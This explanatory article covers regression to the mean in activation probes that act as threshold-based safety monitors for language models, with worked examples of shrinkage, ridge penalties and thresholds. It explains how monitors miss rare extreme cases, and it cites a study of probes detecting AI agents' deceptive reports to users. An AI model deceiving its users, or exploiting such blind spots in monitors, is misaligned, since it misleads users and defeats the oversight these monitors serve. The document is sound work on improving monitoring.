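# Regression to the mean in activation probes and threshold-based safety monitoring

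## Activation probes, scores and alarm thresholds

An activation probe is a small statistical model that estimates a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. The property may be whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is deceptive, or how serious the consequences of a conversation could be. Developers use probes as safety monitors, with software that raises an alarm when a probe's output reaches a fixed threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

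Regression to the mean is the tendency of a case that is extreme on one imperfect measure to be less extreme on another. It matters for probes because common ways of fitting them give outputs that vary less than the quantity they estimate. The extreme states that alarms are meant to catch therefore look milder than they are. How much this weakens the alarm depends on the kind of probe and on how the operator chose the threshold.

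### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Most probes use activations from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that each layer passes to the next. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) probed models whose activations contain 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model with 80 layers, contains 8,192 numbers.

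A linear probe turns this vector into a single number. It multiplies every entry of the activation h by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant, or offset. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction. Tsatsos points out that an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score. Two texts that the model represents very differently can therefore get identical scores.

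The weights come from labelled examples. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". For each prompt, the procedure runs the language model, averages the activations of the last eight tokens, and stores the result with the label. The choice of how to combine tokens matters a good deal in long texts. A fitting routine then looks for the w and b whose scores best match the labels. The language model does not change. Training sets can be much larger. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons.

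Activation probes are attractive because they reuse activations the monitored model already computes, so they add little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probe on Llama-3.3-70B uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor built on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B uses about 16 billion. Cunningham and colleagues report that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with a separate small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, raises the cost of running the system by about a quarter.

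### Yes/no labels and graded quantities

If the label is yes or no, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It converts the score s to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Scores of 0, 2 and 4 become probabilities of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98. Training minimizes cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. If a prompt is unsafe, the loss is about 0.02 when the probe gives it a 0.98 probability of being unsafe, and more than 2 when the probe gives it 0.12.

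When activations have thousands of entries and examples are few, a linear boundary can often separate the two classes almost perfectly, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR*. If the separation is perfect, scaling up all the weights keeps lowering the training loss, so the weights grow without limit. A ridge penalty prevents this by adding a term to the loss that grows with the squared size of the weights. Yes/no probes therefore have ridge penalties too, although the shrinkage is easiest to follow in the graded case.

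The standard tool for predicting a graded quantity, such as a birth year, is linear regression. The formula is still w·h + b, but its output is the predicted amount, with no sigmoid. The fitting routine chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, with or without a ridge penalty. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) set up such a probe for the birth years of named people. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century and took the 4,096-number activation at the last token of each name. Other graded targets include a place or a date (*World Properties without World Models*, 2026), the mark that human graders gave an exam answer (*Inside the Scorer*, 2026), and the rated intensity of a prose passage (*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, 2026).

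The usual measure of success for a graded probe is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, guessing the average every time gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative value. In *Inside the Scorer*, probes on the models' last layer had an R² below zero in 14 of 75 combinations of model and exam part. The birth-year probe did far better. Emneby and colleagues rescaled the years to have a variance of one, and a ridge-penalized probe had a mean squared error of 0.28 on people left out of the fitting, so its R² was roughly 0.72.

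Most safety probes are yes/no classifiers. In *Telling FIBS*, a study of deception detection, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe logistic regression at one layer and one token as the best-studied form of activation probe. Emneby and colleagues concede that most probing in practice is logistic, although their own theory covers only continuous targets. Sometimes the quantity behind the yes/no label is graded. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, and had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10. They then discarded everything rated 4 to 7 and trained on two classes, high and low.

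Because of that choice, a probability of 0.99 from such a probe indicates near-certainty that the conversation belongs to the high class, not how high the stakes are. A conversation rated 8 with unmistakable signs of danger may well score higher than a subtler one rated 10.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

An operator must choose a threshold to turn scores into alarms. For a logistic probe, an obvious choice is a score of 0, where the probability is one half, but the operator can choose another. At any threshold, the monitor can miss a target case or raise an alarm on a harmless one. The table gives invented counts for 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are target cases.

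| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All conversations | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of target cases that raise an alarm, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point at this threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

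The base rate is the share of target cases in all traffic, here 0.1%. It isn't used to calculate the other two rates, but it strongly affects the share of alarms that are correct. Of the 1,059 alarms in the table, only 60 are real, fewer than 6%. If half of the conversations had been target cases, more than 98% of alarms at the same operating point would have been correct. Test sets are often close to balanced, and McKenzie and colleagues balanced theirs exactly, while Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic. Low base rates are why operators care so much about keeping false-positive rates small. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold for their Gemini probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

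A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are used to measure it. At the default threshold of 0, the probes that Tsatsos trained on XSTest flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as requests for health tips, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The detection rate similarly depends on which harmful prompts are tested. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, because those prompts got lower scores.

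The false-positive rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a monitor checks each step of an automated task and has a false-positive rate of 5% per step. If a harmless task has ten steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) uses this calculation to argue that the rate should refer to whatever unit a reviewer handles. Gao then frames the operator's problem as choosing the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that keep false alarms within a fixed limit.

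Research papers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting one half. Suppose two target cases score 9 and 4, and three harmless cases score 6, 3 and 1. The target case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores affects this result. On the same five cases, a threshold of 9 catches one target with no false alarms, while a threshold of 4 catches both targets but also flags one of the three harmless cases.

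Because AUROC averages over every pairing of a positive and a negative example, it can be high even when a probe detects little at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false statements in the reports that AI agents give their users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few runs, but detection rose from 19% to 100% within a range of false-positive rates that contributes very little to AUROC. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues call ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates, and they replaced it with a version that gives equal weight to each tenfold step in the false-positive rate between 0.1% and 10%.

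### A running example

To illustrate the effect of shrinkage, suppose that every conversation has a true risk that careful human raters could establish given enough time. Across all traffic, true risk is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15. A graded probe predicts this risk from activations with an R² of 0.5. The operator wants an alarm whenever the true risk reaches 80.

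A true risk of 80 is 60 points, or four standard deviations, above the mean. In a normal distribution, about 32 cases in a million are at least that high, which is the base rate. The variance of the true risk is 15², or 225. The probe explains half of it and leaves 112.5 unexplained, so its typical error is the square root of 112.5, or about 10.6 points.

An R² of 0.5 is middling for a graded probe and lower than the birth-year result. The intensity probe in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ratings, and squaring that gives 0.45 as a rough estimate of its R². The bell curve is a less realistic assumption than the R². It puts about 9% of conversations below a risk of zero, whereas real risk ratings would more likely bunch near the bottom of the scale with a long upper tail. Assuming a bell curve simplifies the arithmetic, but the share of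 cases above 80 is the figure most sensitive to that assumption.

The operator sees only the probe's score, not the true risk. If fitting has pulled the probe's predictions toward the average of 20, an alarm set at a score of 80 may miss cases whose true risk is above 80, even though the score predicts the risk on the same scale.

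## Three effects called regression to the mean

Even with no penalty and unlimited training data, the probe in the running example would give predictions closer to the average than the true risks are. This is because activations contain only some of the information about how risky a conversation is, and when information is missing, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary less than the quantity they predict.

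People use the phrase "regression to the mean" for this narrowing and for two other effects. The first is that cases picked for an extreme score on a noisy measure tend to score closer to the average when someone measures them again. The second is that a penalty on a probe's weights, applied during fitting, pulls its predictions further toward the average than missing information alone would. The distinction matters because a developer can weaken a penalty but can't supply missing information by changing it, and a drop on re-measurement may not need fixing.

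### Why the best predictions vary less than the truth

Each true risk is the sum of a prediction and an error:

true risk = prediction + error

For the best prediction, meaning the one with the smallest mean squared error, the errors average zero and have no correlation with the predictions. Suppose they did have one, and errors tended to be positive where predictions were high. Stretching the predictions a little would then reduce the squared error, so they could not have been the best. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up:

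Var(true risk) = Var(prediction) + Var(error)

R² is one minus the error's share of the total variance. The prediction's share is therefore R² itself:

Var(prediction) = R² · Var(true risk)

In the running example, the variance of the predictions is 0.5 × 225 = 112.5, so their standard deviation is 10.6 points, compared with 15 for the true risks.

### Grouping by truth and grouping by prediction

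Whether the narrower predictions understate extreme cases depends on how one groups the cases. Take all conversations with a true risk of exactly 80. To find their average prediction, we need the slope of the line that predicts the probe's output from the true risk. That slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the true risk. Since the error is uncorrelated with the prediction, the covariance equals Var(prediction), and the slope is R². Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the resulting formula for ordinary least squares, which has no penalty:

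average prediction at true risk t = mean + R² · (t − mean)

For a true risk of 80, the average prediction is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50, which is 30 points too low.

Individual predictions scatter around that 50. The squared correlation between prediction and truth is also R², so fixing the true risk halves the predictions' variance from 112.5 to 56.25, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the general result that for an ideal forecast of a normally distributed outcome, the remaining variance is R²(1 − R²) times the variance of the outcome.

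An alarm set at a prediction of 80 is thus 30 points, or four standard deviations, above the average prediction for these conversations, and about 3 in 100,000 of them reach it. The alarm does barely better across all conversations with a true risk of 80 or more. In a billion conversations, about 32,000 have a true risk that high. The alarm sounds for about 8 of the billion, and only about 4 of those are among the 32,000.

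Among conversations with a prediction of exactly 50, the errors average zero, so the true risks average 50, as the probe predicted. These true risks have a standard deviation of 10.6, and about 1 in 430 of the conversations has a true risk of 80 or more.

| Group of conversations | Average true risk | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Prediction of 80 | 80 | 80 |
| True risk of 50 | 50 | 35 |
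| Prediction of 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rows are consistent because moderately alarming activations are far more common than extremely alarming ones. Very few conversations with a true risk of 80 get all 60 points above the mean from the part that the probe can predict. Most have a moderately high prediction and a large positive error, which comes from something the activations do not reveal. On average, the prediction and the error each contribute 30 points.

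Researchers disagree about whether to call this a bias. Lee and Chen call it one and propose a form of regression that removes it. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) takes the opposite view. It used a neural network to estimate the infrared light and dust of galaxies. The network underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest, most visibly for dust temperature, where its R² was 0.46. The paper attributes this to missing information and argues against correcting it, because training already removes any average error among cases that share a prediction.

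Both positions are correct for their own way of grouping cases, and both groupings matter to a monitor's operator. The detection rate is calculated on cases grouped by true risk. An operator who sets the alarm at a prediction of 80 to catch true risks of 80 will miss nearly all of them. A reviewer deciding how urgently to treat an alarm has only the prediction, which is accurate for that purpose without correction.

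Estimated differences between groups of conversations shrink too. Lee and Chen show that when researchers estimate an association using predictions in place of true outcomes, the estimate is multiplied by R². If R² is 0.5 and a new product feature raises true risk by 10 points on average, the probe's average prediction would rise by only 5, provided the feature affects the predictions only through the true risk.

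Looking only at extreme cases can be misleading, however. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best available forecast with a deliberately bad one that added 2.5 standard deviations to it. Over all outcomes, the bad forecast had about ten times the mean squared error, 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes, its error was lower, 1.61 against 2.12. A team that tested graded probes only on known disasters could similarly choose a probe that overstates everything. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. A detection rate groups cases by the truth, but it is safe to use alongside a false-positive rate, which would be high for a probe that gives high scores to everything.

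The same trade-off limits attempts to correct predictions that are pulled toward the mean. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) removed this pull from two kinds of penalized regression and found that the corrected models generally had a higher mean squared error.

Grouping by prediction also helps separate a penalty's effect from the effect of missing information. Suppose the training data are ample and a penalty cuts every prediction's distance from 20 by a fifth. Conversations with a true risk of 80 now have an average prediction of 44, and conversations with a prediction of 44 have an average true risk of 50, so the probe understates high risks in both groupings. Both effects can occur in real graded probes. *World Properties without World Models*, for example, fits its probes with ridge regression and chooses the penalty strength by testing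 twenty values, from 0.01 to 1,000, on held-out training examples.

### Noise in the activations

Noise in a probe's inputs also flattens its predictions. Imagine that one number in the activation follows the true risk exactly, apart from random noise. On a plot of risk against that number, the noise spreads the points sideways without moving them up or down, so the best-fitting line becomes less steep. Statisticians call this attenuation. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, gives the factor by which the slope shrinks:

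attenuation factor = 1 / (1 + (noise SD / signal SD)²)

Noise a tenth as large as the signal reduces the slope by 1%, and noise as large as the signal halves it. Ting confirmed the formula in simulations with perfect labels and inputs spread evenly over their range, so a shortage of extreme examples did not cause the flattening. A larger training set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the flattened line.

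With a single input and perfect labels, the attenuation factor equals R², so attenuation is the narrowing described above, caused specifically by error in the input. Errors in the labels leave the slope unchanged on average, but they can still make a probe look worse than it is. If raters' scores in the running example had random errors with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, a probe with an R² of 0.5 against the true risk would have an R² of only 0.4 against the ratings. A plot of predictions against ratings would therefore look flatter than a plot of predictions against the true risk.

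Ting studies starlight, which instruments measure with error. A language model computes its activations, so they have no instrument error. The nearest equivalent is variation along the probe's direction that is unrelated to risk, such as variation due to topic, phrasing or language.

An activation has thousands of entries, and whether they reduce attenuation depends on what they carry. Ting finds that adding independent inputs of equal strength leaves the attenuation unchanged. If many inputs carry the same signal with separate noise, the noise partly cancels out, but predictions from simulated high-quality spectra with many related inputs were still off by around a percent. In the formula for many inputs, the noise adds a constant to each input's variance, as a ridge penalty does.

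A change in the noise between training and use causes a different problem. Suppose noise and signal had equal variance in training, which gives the R² of 0.5 in the running example, and the noise variance then doubles in real traffic. The weights are now too large for the noisier inputs. Conversations with a prediction of 50 have an average true risk of only 40, so the probe overstates their risk. If real traffic is less noisy than the training set, the probe understates their risk instead. Predictions can therefore be expected to match the average true risk only when the training data resemble real traffic.

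### Measuring extreme cases again

The name comes from studies of heredity. Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, and averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". The children of tall couples were taller than average, but on average by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents.

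Galton then read his table in the other direction, from children to parents. He found that the mid-parent of an exceptionally tall man was, on average, only one-third as far from average height as the man himself. He explained that ordinary parents are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional ones. For the same reason, most conversations with a true risk of 80 have moderate predictions.

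The two fractions differ because a slope is the correlation multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations. Averaging two parents makes mid-parents less variable than individuals by a factor of the square root of 2. A correlation of about 0.47 therefore gives a slope of two-thirds when predicting children from mid-parents and one-third when predicting mid-parents from children. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, concludes that the effect is statistical, not genetic. Galton explained the children's regression biologically, arguing that remote ancestry dilutes what parents pass on, but this cannot explain why parents also regress, since children do not influence their parents' heights.

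Measured in standard deviations from the average, the rule is simple when the relationship is linear:

expected second value = correlation × first value

*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which parents' and children's heights have a correlation of 0.5. If parents are one standard deviation above average, their children are expected to be half a standard deviation above average. Unless the correlation is perfect, the second value is expected to be fewer standard deviations from the mean than the first.

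This is consistent with the earlier result that conversations with a prediction of 80 have an average true risk of 80, because the drop here is in standard deviations, not points. The predictions vary less than the true risks, so a prediction of 80 is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean prediction, while a true risk of 80 is four standard deviations above the mean true risk. No further drop in points should follow, because the best prediction, unlike a raw score, is already adjusted toward the average.

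### Two ways to misread flagged conversations

Suppose the scores of two monitors have a correlation of 0.7 across all traffic, and an operator runs the second monitor on conversations that scored four standard deviations above the mean on the first. Those conversations should average 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 standard deviations above the mean on the second monitor. Imperfect correlation alone is enough to produce this drop, so the drop doesn't show that the second monitor is less sensitive or that the first one's scores are inflated.

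Selecting in the opposite direction would test this. Conversations that score 4 on the second monitor should also average 2.8 on the first. If only one direction shows a drop, the drop has another cause. Serious attacks might form a distinct cluster that both monitors score very highly. A correlation measured on ordinary traffic would then predict too large a drop.

The other misreading is to credit a fix for a drop in scores that regression to the mean would produce anyway. Suppose a developer collects conversations that scored four standard deviations above average, changes the system's instructions, and has the model answer the same requests again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the scores change even if the new instructions have no effect. With a test-retest correlation of 0.7, the average score of these conversations falls from 4 to 2.8. If the scores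 follow a bell curve, the new ones have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71, around that average, and only about 5% reach 4 again. The developer could accurately report that about 95% of the cases now score below 4, even though the fix did nothing.

The error occurs only if something varies between the two measurements. If the developer scores the same text twice with the same model and probe, the activations are the same, so the score does not change. The false improvement is larger when the repeat test is noisier or the cases are more extreme.

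In medicine, *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a program in Camden, New Jersey, in which nurses and social workers supported patients with unusually frequent hospital stays. The study randomly assigned 800 patients to the program or to usual care, and admissions fell similarly in both groups. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program's patients and 61.7% of the others were back in hospital. Comparing only the program's patients in the six months before and after enrollment would have suggested that the program had reduced admissions by 38 percentage points.

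Random assignment works because it comes after the selection. Both groups were chosen for the same extreme values, so both should regress by the same amount, and the difference between them estimates the effect of the program. The developer can do the same by splitting the flagged requests at random, applying the fix to one half, and running both halves again. If the fix has no effect, both halves should average about 2.8. The groups must be large enough, though, because even with 800 patients, the confidence interval in the Camden trial ran from a reduction of 6 percentage points to an increase of almost 8.

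Checking unflagged cases can also reveal the error. Senn simulated two blood pressure readings for 1,000 untreated people, with the same overall distribution both times. The 285 people with high first readings averaged more than 2 millimeters of mercury lower on the second. Some of the other 715 moved from normal to high, but a doctor who retested only the people with high first readings would miss them. A developer can check for this error by rerunning a random sample of all requests, both flagged and unflagged. If the fix does nothing, new alarms among the previously unflagged requests should replace those that disappeared, and the overall alarm rate should stay about the same.

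Unflagged cases, however, can't stand in for an untreated flagged group, because their average lies below that of all traffic and tends to rise slightly on re-measurement. Subtracting their change from the flagged group's change would make a useless fix look even better. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* suggests comparing with periods in which no one intervened. For a monitor, that can mean rerunning the flagged requests once before the fix and using the second scores as the baseline. The drop from 4 to 2.8 then happens before the fix, and any further fall in the average needs an explanation other than regression to the mean.

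## How a ridge penalty shrinks a probe's predictions

Missing information narrows the spread of a probe's predictions, and a ridge penalty narrows it further. The penalty hardly affects what the probe learns from directions in which the training activations vary a lot, but it removes most of what the probe learns from directions in which they vary little. A dangerous state that appears in only a few training examples adds little variance, so the penalty can erase most of its effect on the score.

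### The ridge solution, direction by direction

Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed the method for regressions with correlated inputs, where ordinary least squares often gives unreliable weights. For a graded probe, the fitting routine minimizes

sum of squared errors + λ · (sum of squared weights)

The solution is simplest after subtracting the training averages from the activations and the labels. Let H be the table of activations, with one row per training example, and y the list of labels. The best weights are then

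w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. A positive λ adds the same amount to every diagonal entry of HᵀH, which keeps the inverse from becoming huge when some inputs nearly duplicate others.

Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression* notes that the penalty does not apply to the offset. As λ grows, the weights approach zero, so every prediction approaches the average label in the training set. If half of the training examples are dangerous, that average is far above the average in real traffic.

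For values of λ between these extremes, it helps to split the problem up. The singular value decomposition of H gives a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components, along which the training activations are uncorrelated. Each direction has a singular value d. Its square is the number of examples, n, times the variance of the activations along that direction. Because coordinates along different directions are uncorrelated, the routine can fit each direction separately. If example j has the coordinate zⱼ, the routine picks the coefficient c that minimizes

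Σ(c·zⱼ − yⱼ)² + λc²

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = Σzⱼyⱼ / (d² + λ). Without the penalty, the denominator is just d². Each direction therefore keeps the following share of its unpenalized coefficient:

retained fraction = d² / (d² + λ)

With 3,000 examples and a λ of 1,000, a direction with a variance of 10 keeps 97% of its coefficient. A direction with a variance of 1 keeps 75%, one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 23%, and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 3%.

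Since these fractions differ, the penalty both shortens w and turns it toward high-variance directions. Emneby and colleagues, who derive an equivalent formula, add that even a very strong penalty does not favor directions based on variance alone. The coefficient also depends on Σzⱼyⱼ, so a high-variance direction unrelated to the label gets no weight.

### How developers choose λ

How much a given λ shrinks a probe's coefficients depends on the number of examples and the scale of the activations. Emneby and colleagues used a λ of 10,000 on a layer of Llama-2-7B. With 8,000 examples, this halves the coefficient of a direction whose variance is 1.25, but it barely shrinks the coefficient of the layer's largest principal component, which had a variance of 25,570.

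According to Columbia Public Health, Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive λ always gives a lower mean squared error than ordinary least squares. The best λ depends on the unknown true coefficients, so developers have to estimate it from data, and there is no consensus on how. Hoerl and Kennard used the ridge trace, a plot of the coefficients against λ, to look for a value at which the coefficients have stabilized.

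*Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter* (Golub, Heath and Wahba, 1979) describes a common way to choose λ automatically. The method is an efficient version of leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others and picks the λ that gives the smallest errors. *World Properties without World Models* uses this method to set its penalties.

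Early stopping can shrink a probe's predictions without an explicit λ, because training ends before the weights reach their full size. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimizes half the sum of squared errors. After t steps of size η, the coefficient along a direction with singular value d is a fraction 1 − (1 − ηd²)ᵗ of its unpenalized value. This fraction approaches 1 faster in high-variance directions, so early stopping shrinks low-variance directions more, much as a ridge penalty with λ = 1/(ηt) does.

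Weight decay reduces every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. This is equivalent to a ridge penalty in plain gradient descent, but only approximately equivalent for optimizers that adapt the step size to each weight, such as Adam.

### A state with three training examples

Suppose a language model represents one dangerous state as a shift of 5 units along a direction of its own. The activation's coordinate along that direction is 5 when the state is present and 0 when it is absent. Nothing else moves the activation along that direction, and the coordinate is uncorrelated with all others. If a fraction p of the training examples contain the state, the variance is p(1 − p)a², where a is the size of the shift. The formula becomes

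retained fraction = n·p(1 − p)a² / (n·p(1 − p)a² + λ)

Suppose also that the true risk is 80 when the state is present and averages 20 when it is absent. The table uses 3,000 training examples and a λ of 1,000.

| Share of examples with the state | Number of examples | Retained fraction | Predicted risk when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.95 | 78 |
| 1% | 30 | 0.43 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.07 | 24 |

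An unpenalized probe would predict 80 in every row. The state can be read exactly from the activation, so none of the error comes from missing information. Early stopping shrinks predictions in a similar way. With ηt equal to 1/1,000 and small steps, the retained fractions are 1.00, 0.52 and 0.07.

For a rare state, the retained fraction depends mainly on the number of examples that contain the state. It reaches one half at about λ/a² such examples, which is 40 here. Collecting 100 times as much data at the same 0.1% rarity would give 300 examples and raise the fraction from 0.07 to 0.88, as long as λ stayed at 1,000. But some software minimizes the average error instead of the sum. A fixed λ then amounts to a total penalty that grows with the dataset, so more data at the same rarity does not raise the fraction.

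Cross-validation is unlikely to fix the problem. Three predictions that are each 56 points too low add only about 3 to the mean squared error over 3,000 examples. If the other errors have a variance of 112.5, as in the running example, correcting these three completely would lower the mean squared error by less than 3%. A weaker penalty would also apply to every other direction, where it could easily add more error than it removes from these three predictions.

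The calculation depends on how the developer prepares the activations. Gao and colleagues divide each entry of the activation by its standard deviation before fitting, so that a few high-variance entries do not dominate the choice of λ. If one entry encoded only the rare state, this step would give that entry a variance of 1 however rare the state was, and the retained fraction would be 0.75 in all three rows. But language models usually spread a feature over many entries that also carry other information, so even after rescaling, the activations vary much less along the rare state's direction than along those of common states.

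The penalty matters most when the language model represents a rare state with little background noise. Suppose unrelated variation with a variance of 1 also moves activations along the rare state's direction, and the probe can't cancel it using other directions. With three examples, the predicted difference between presence and absence falls to 1.8% of the true difference. Removing the penalty raises this only to 2.4%, because most of the loss now comes from attenuation, the flattening caused by noisy inputs.

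Balancing the training set limits shrinkage for the most common kinds of harm, but rare subtypes are still at risk. If half of the training examples are harmful and all of the harmful ones share a feature, that feature is in the 50% row and loses almost nothing. A feature found only in a subtype that makes up 1% of the harmful half, or 15 examples out of 3,000, would keep 27% of its coefficient. In Anthropic's set of about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, a subtype making up 0.1% of the harmful half would have 35 examples, enough to keep 47% under the same assumptions. The subtype's total score may fall by less, since a rare attack may share other features with common attacks. The probe mostly loses the additional evidence that distinguishes the rare attack from common ones.

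### The case for a penalty

The formula treats all low-variance directions alike, whether a direction varies little because it represents a rare dangerous state or because it represents nothing relevant. Most of an activation's thousands of directions probably have little to do with any given label.

Without a penalty, irrelevant directions can get large weights by chance. Emneby and colleagues show that in a finite sample, a direction unrelated to the label typically gets an unpenalized weight of about

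(SD of the label) / (SD along the direction · √n)

With 3,000 examples and a label standard deviation of 15, an unpenalized probe gives an accidental weight of about 2.7 to a direction along which the activations have a standard deviation of 0.1. If that standard deviation is 0.01, the weight is about 27. A λ of 1,000 reduces these weights to about 0.08 and 0.008, so the directions along which the activations vary least get the smallest accidental weights instead of the largest.

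Emneby and colleagues then tested whether probes pick directions that a language model uses. In their birth-year experiment, they replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with a second person's. If Llama-2-7B uses that direction for birth years, the decade it predicts should move toward the second person's decade. For comparison, they trained another direction on the results of such swaps, a method known as distributed alignment search.

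| | Unpenalized probe | Ridge probe | Direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting birth year (training data) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Error in the model's decade after a swap | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Variance along the direction | 0.02 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Angle to the direction trained on swaps | 85° | 26° | 0° |

The unpenalized probe fitted the training data best, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the activations alone. To check whether a useful direction was hidden among several useless ones, Emneby and colleagues searched the space spanned by the 100 principal components with the largest unpenalized weights. They found no direction that affected the prediction.

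The ridge probe was also better at predicting birth years for new people. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the data, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on those examples to 0.38 on the remaining 20%. The ridge probe's error only rose from 0.27 to 0.28.

A second experiment used a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial random process with three hidden states, for which the correct output after any intervention is known exactly. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe's error was 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe, but steering the transformer along the unpenalized probe's directions had almost no effect. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 92% of that probe's squared weight. A probe can therefore predict well on new examples while relying on directions that the model does not use.

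These results support using a penalty, but it can be too strong. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its performance in the interventions, and even stronger penalties did worse. They tested only one large language model. Their theory explains why unpenalized probes go wrong, but it doesn't prove that ridge probes find the right direction.

A monitor also has a different purpose, which is to predict dangerous states whether or not the model uses the direction that reveals them. The birth-year experiment favors the penalty on that criterion, but the results from the small transformer do not. Unused directions could still make a monitor less reliable if their correlation with danger disappeared in new kinds of text, but Emneby and colleagues did not test their probes on such text.

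### Predictions that leave the label range

A ridge penalty limits the size of a probe's weights but not the size of the activations the probe is later applied to, so its predictions can spread out instead of narrowing on new kinds of text.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found this with probes for language proficiency. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections, written by learners of seven languages and graded on a five-step scale from beginner to advanced. The probes read activations from embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a vector. The linear probe was a ridge regression with a λ of 1. They tested it on held-out essays from the same mix of collections, and then on whole collections left out of training.

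On the familiar mix, the linear probe for the embedding model Qwen3-4B occasionally predicted levels beyond either end of the scale. On unfamiliar collections it did so far more often, especially after about layer 25. Its agreement with the human grades, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.67 to 0.40 at the best layer for each test. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word lengths scored 0.34 on those collections, not far below the probe.

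This can happen because the score is computed as w·h + b. If the activations from a new collection lie far from the training average along w, the score shifts with them, even if the difference has nothing to do with proficiency. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the probes had learned features of particular collections, such as topic and language. A similar failure in a risk monitor could cause false alarms on unfamiliar harmless traffic and give unfamiliar dangerous traffic scores that are too low.

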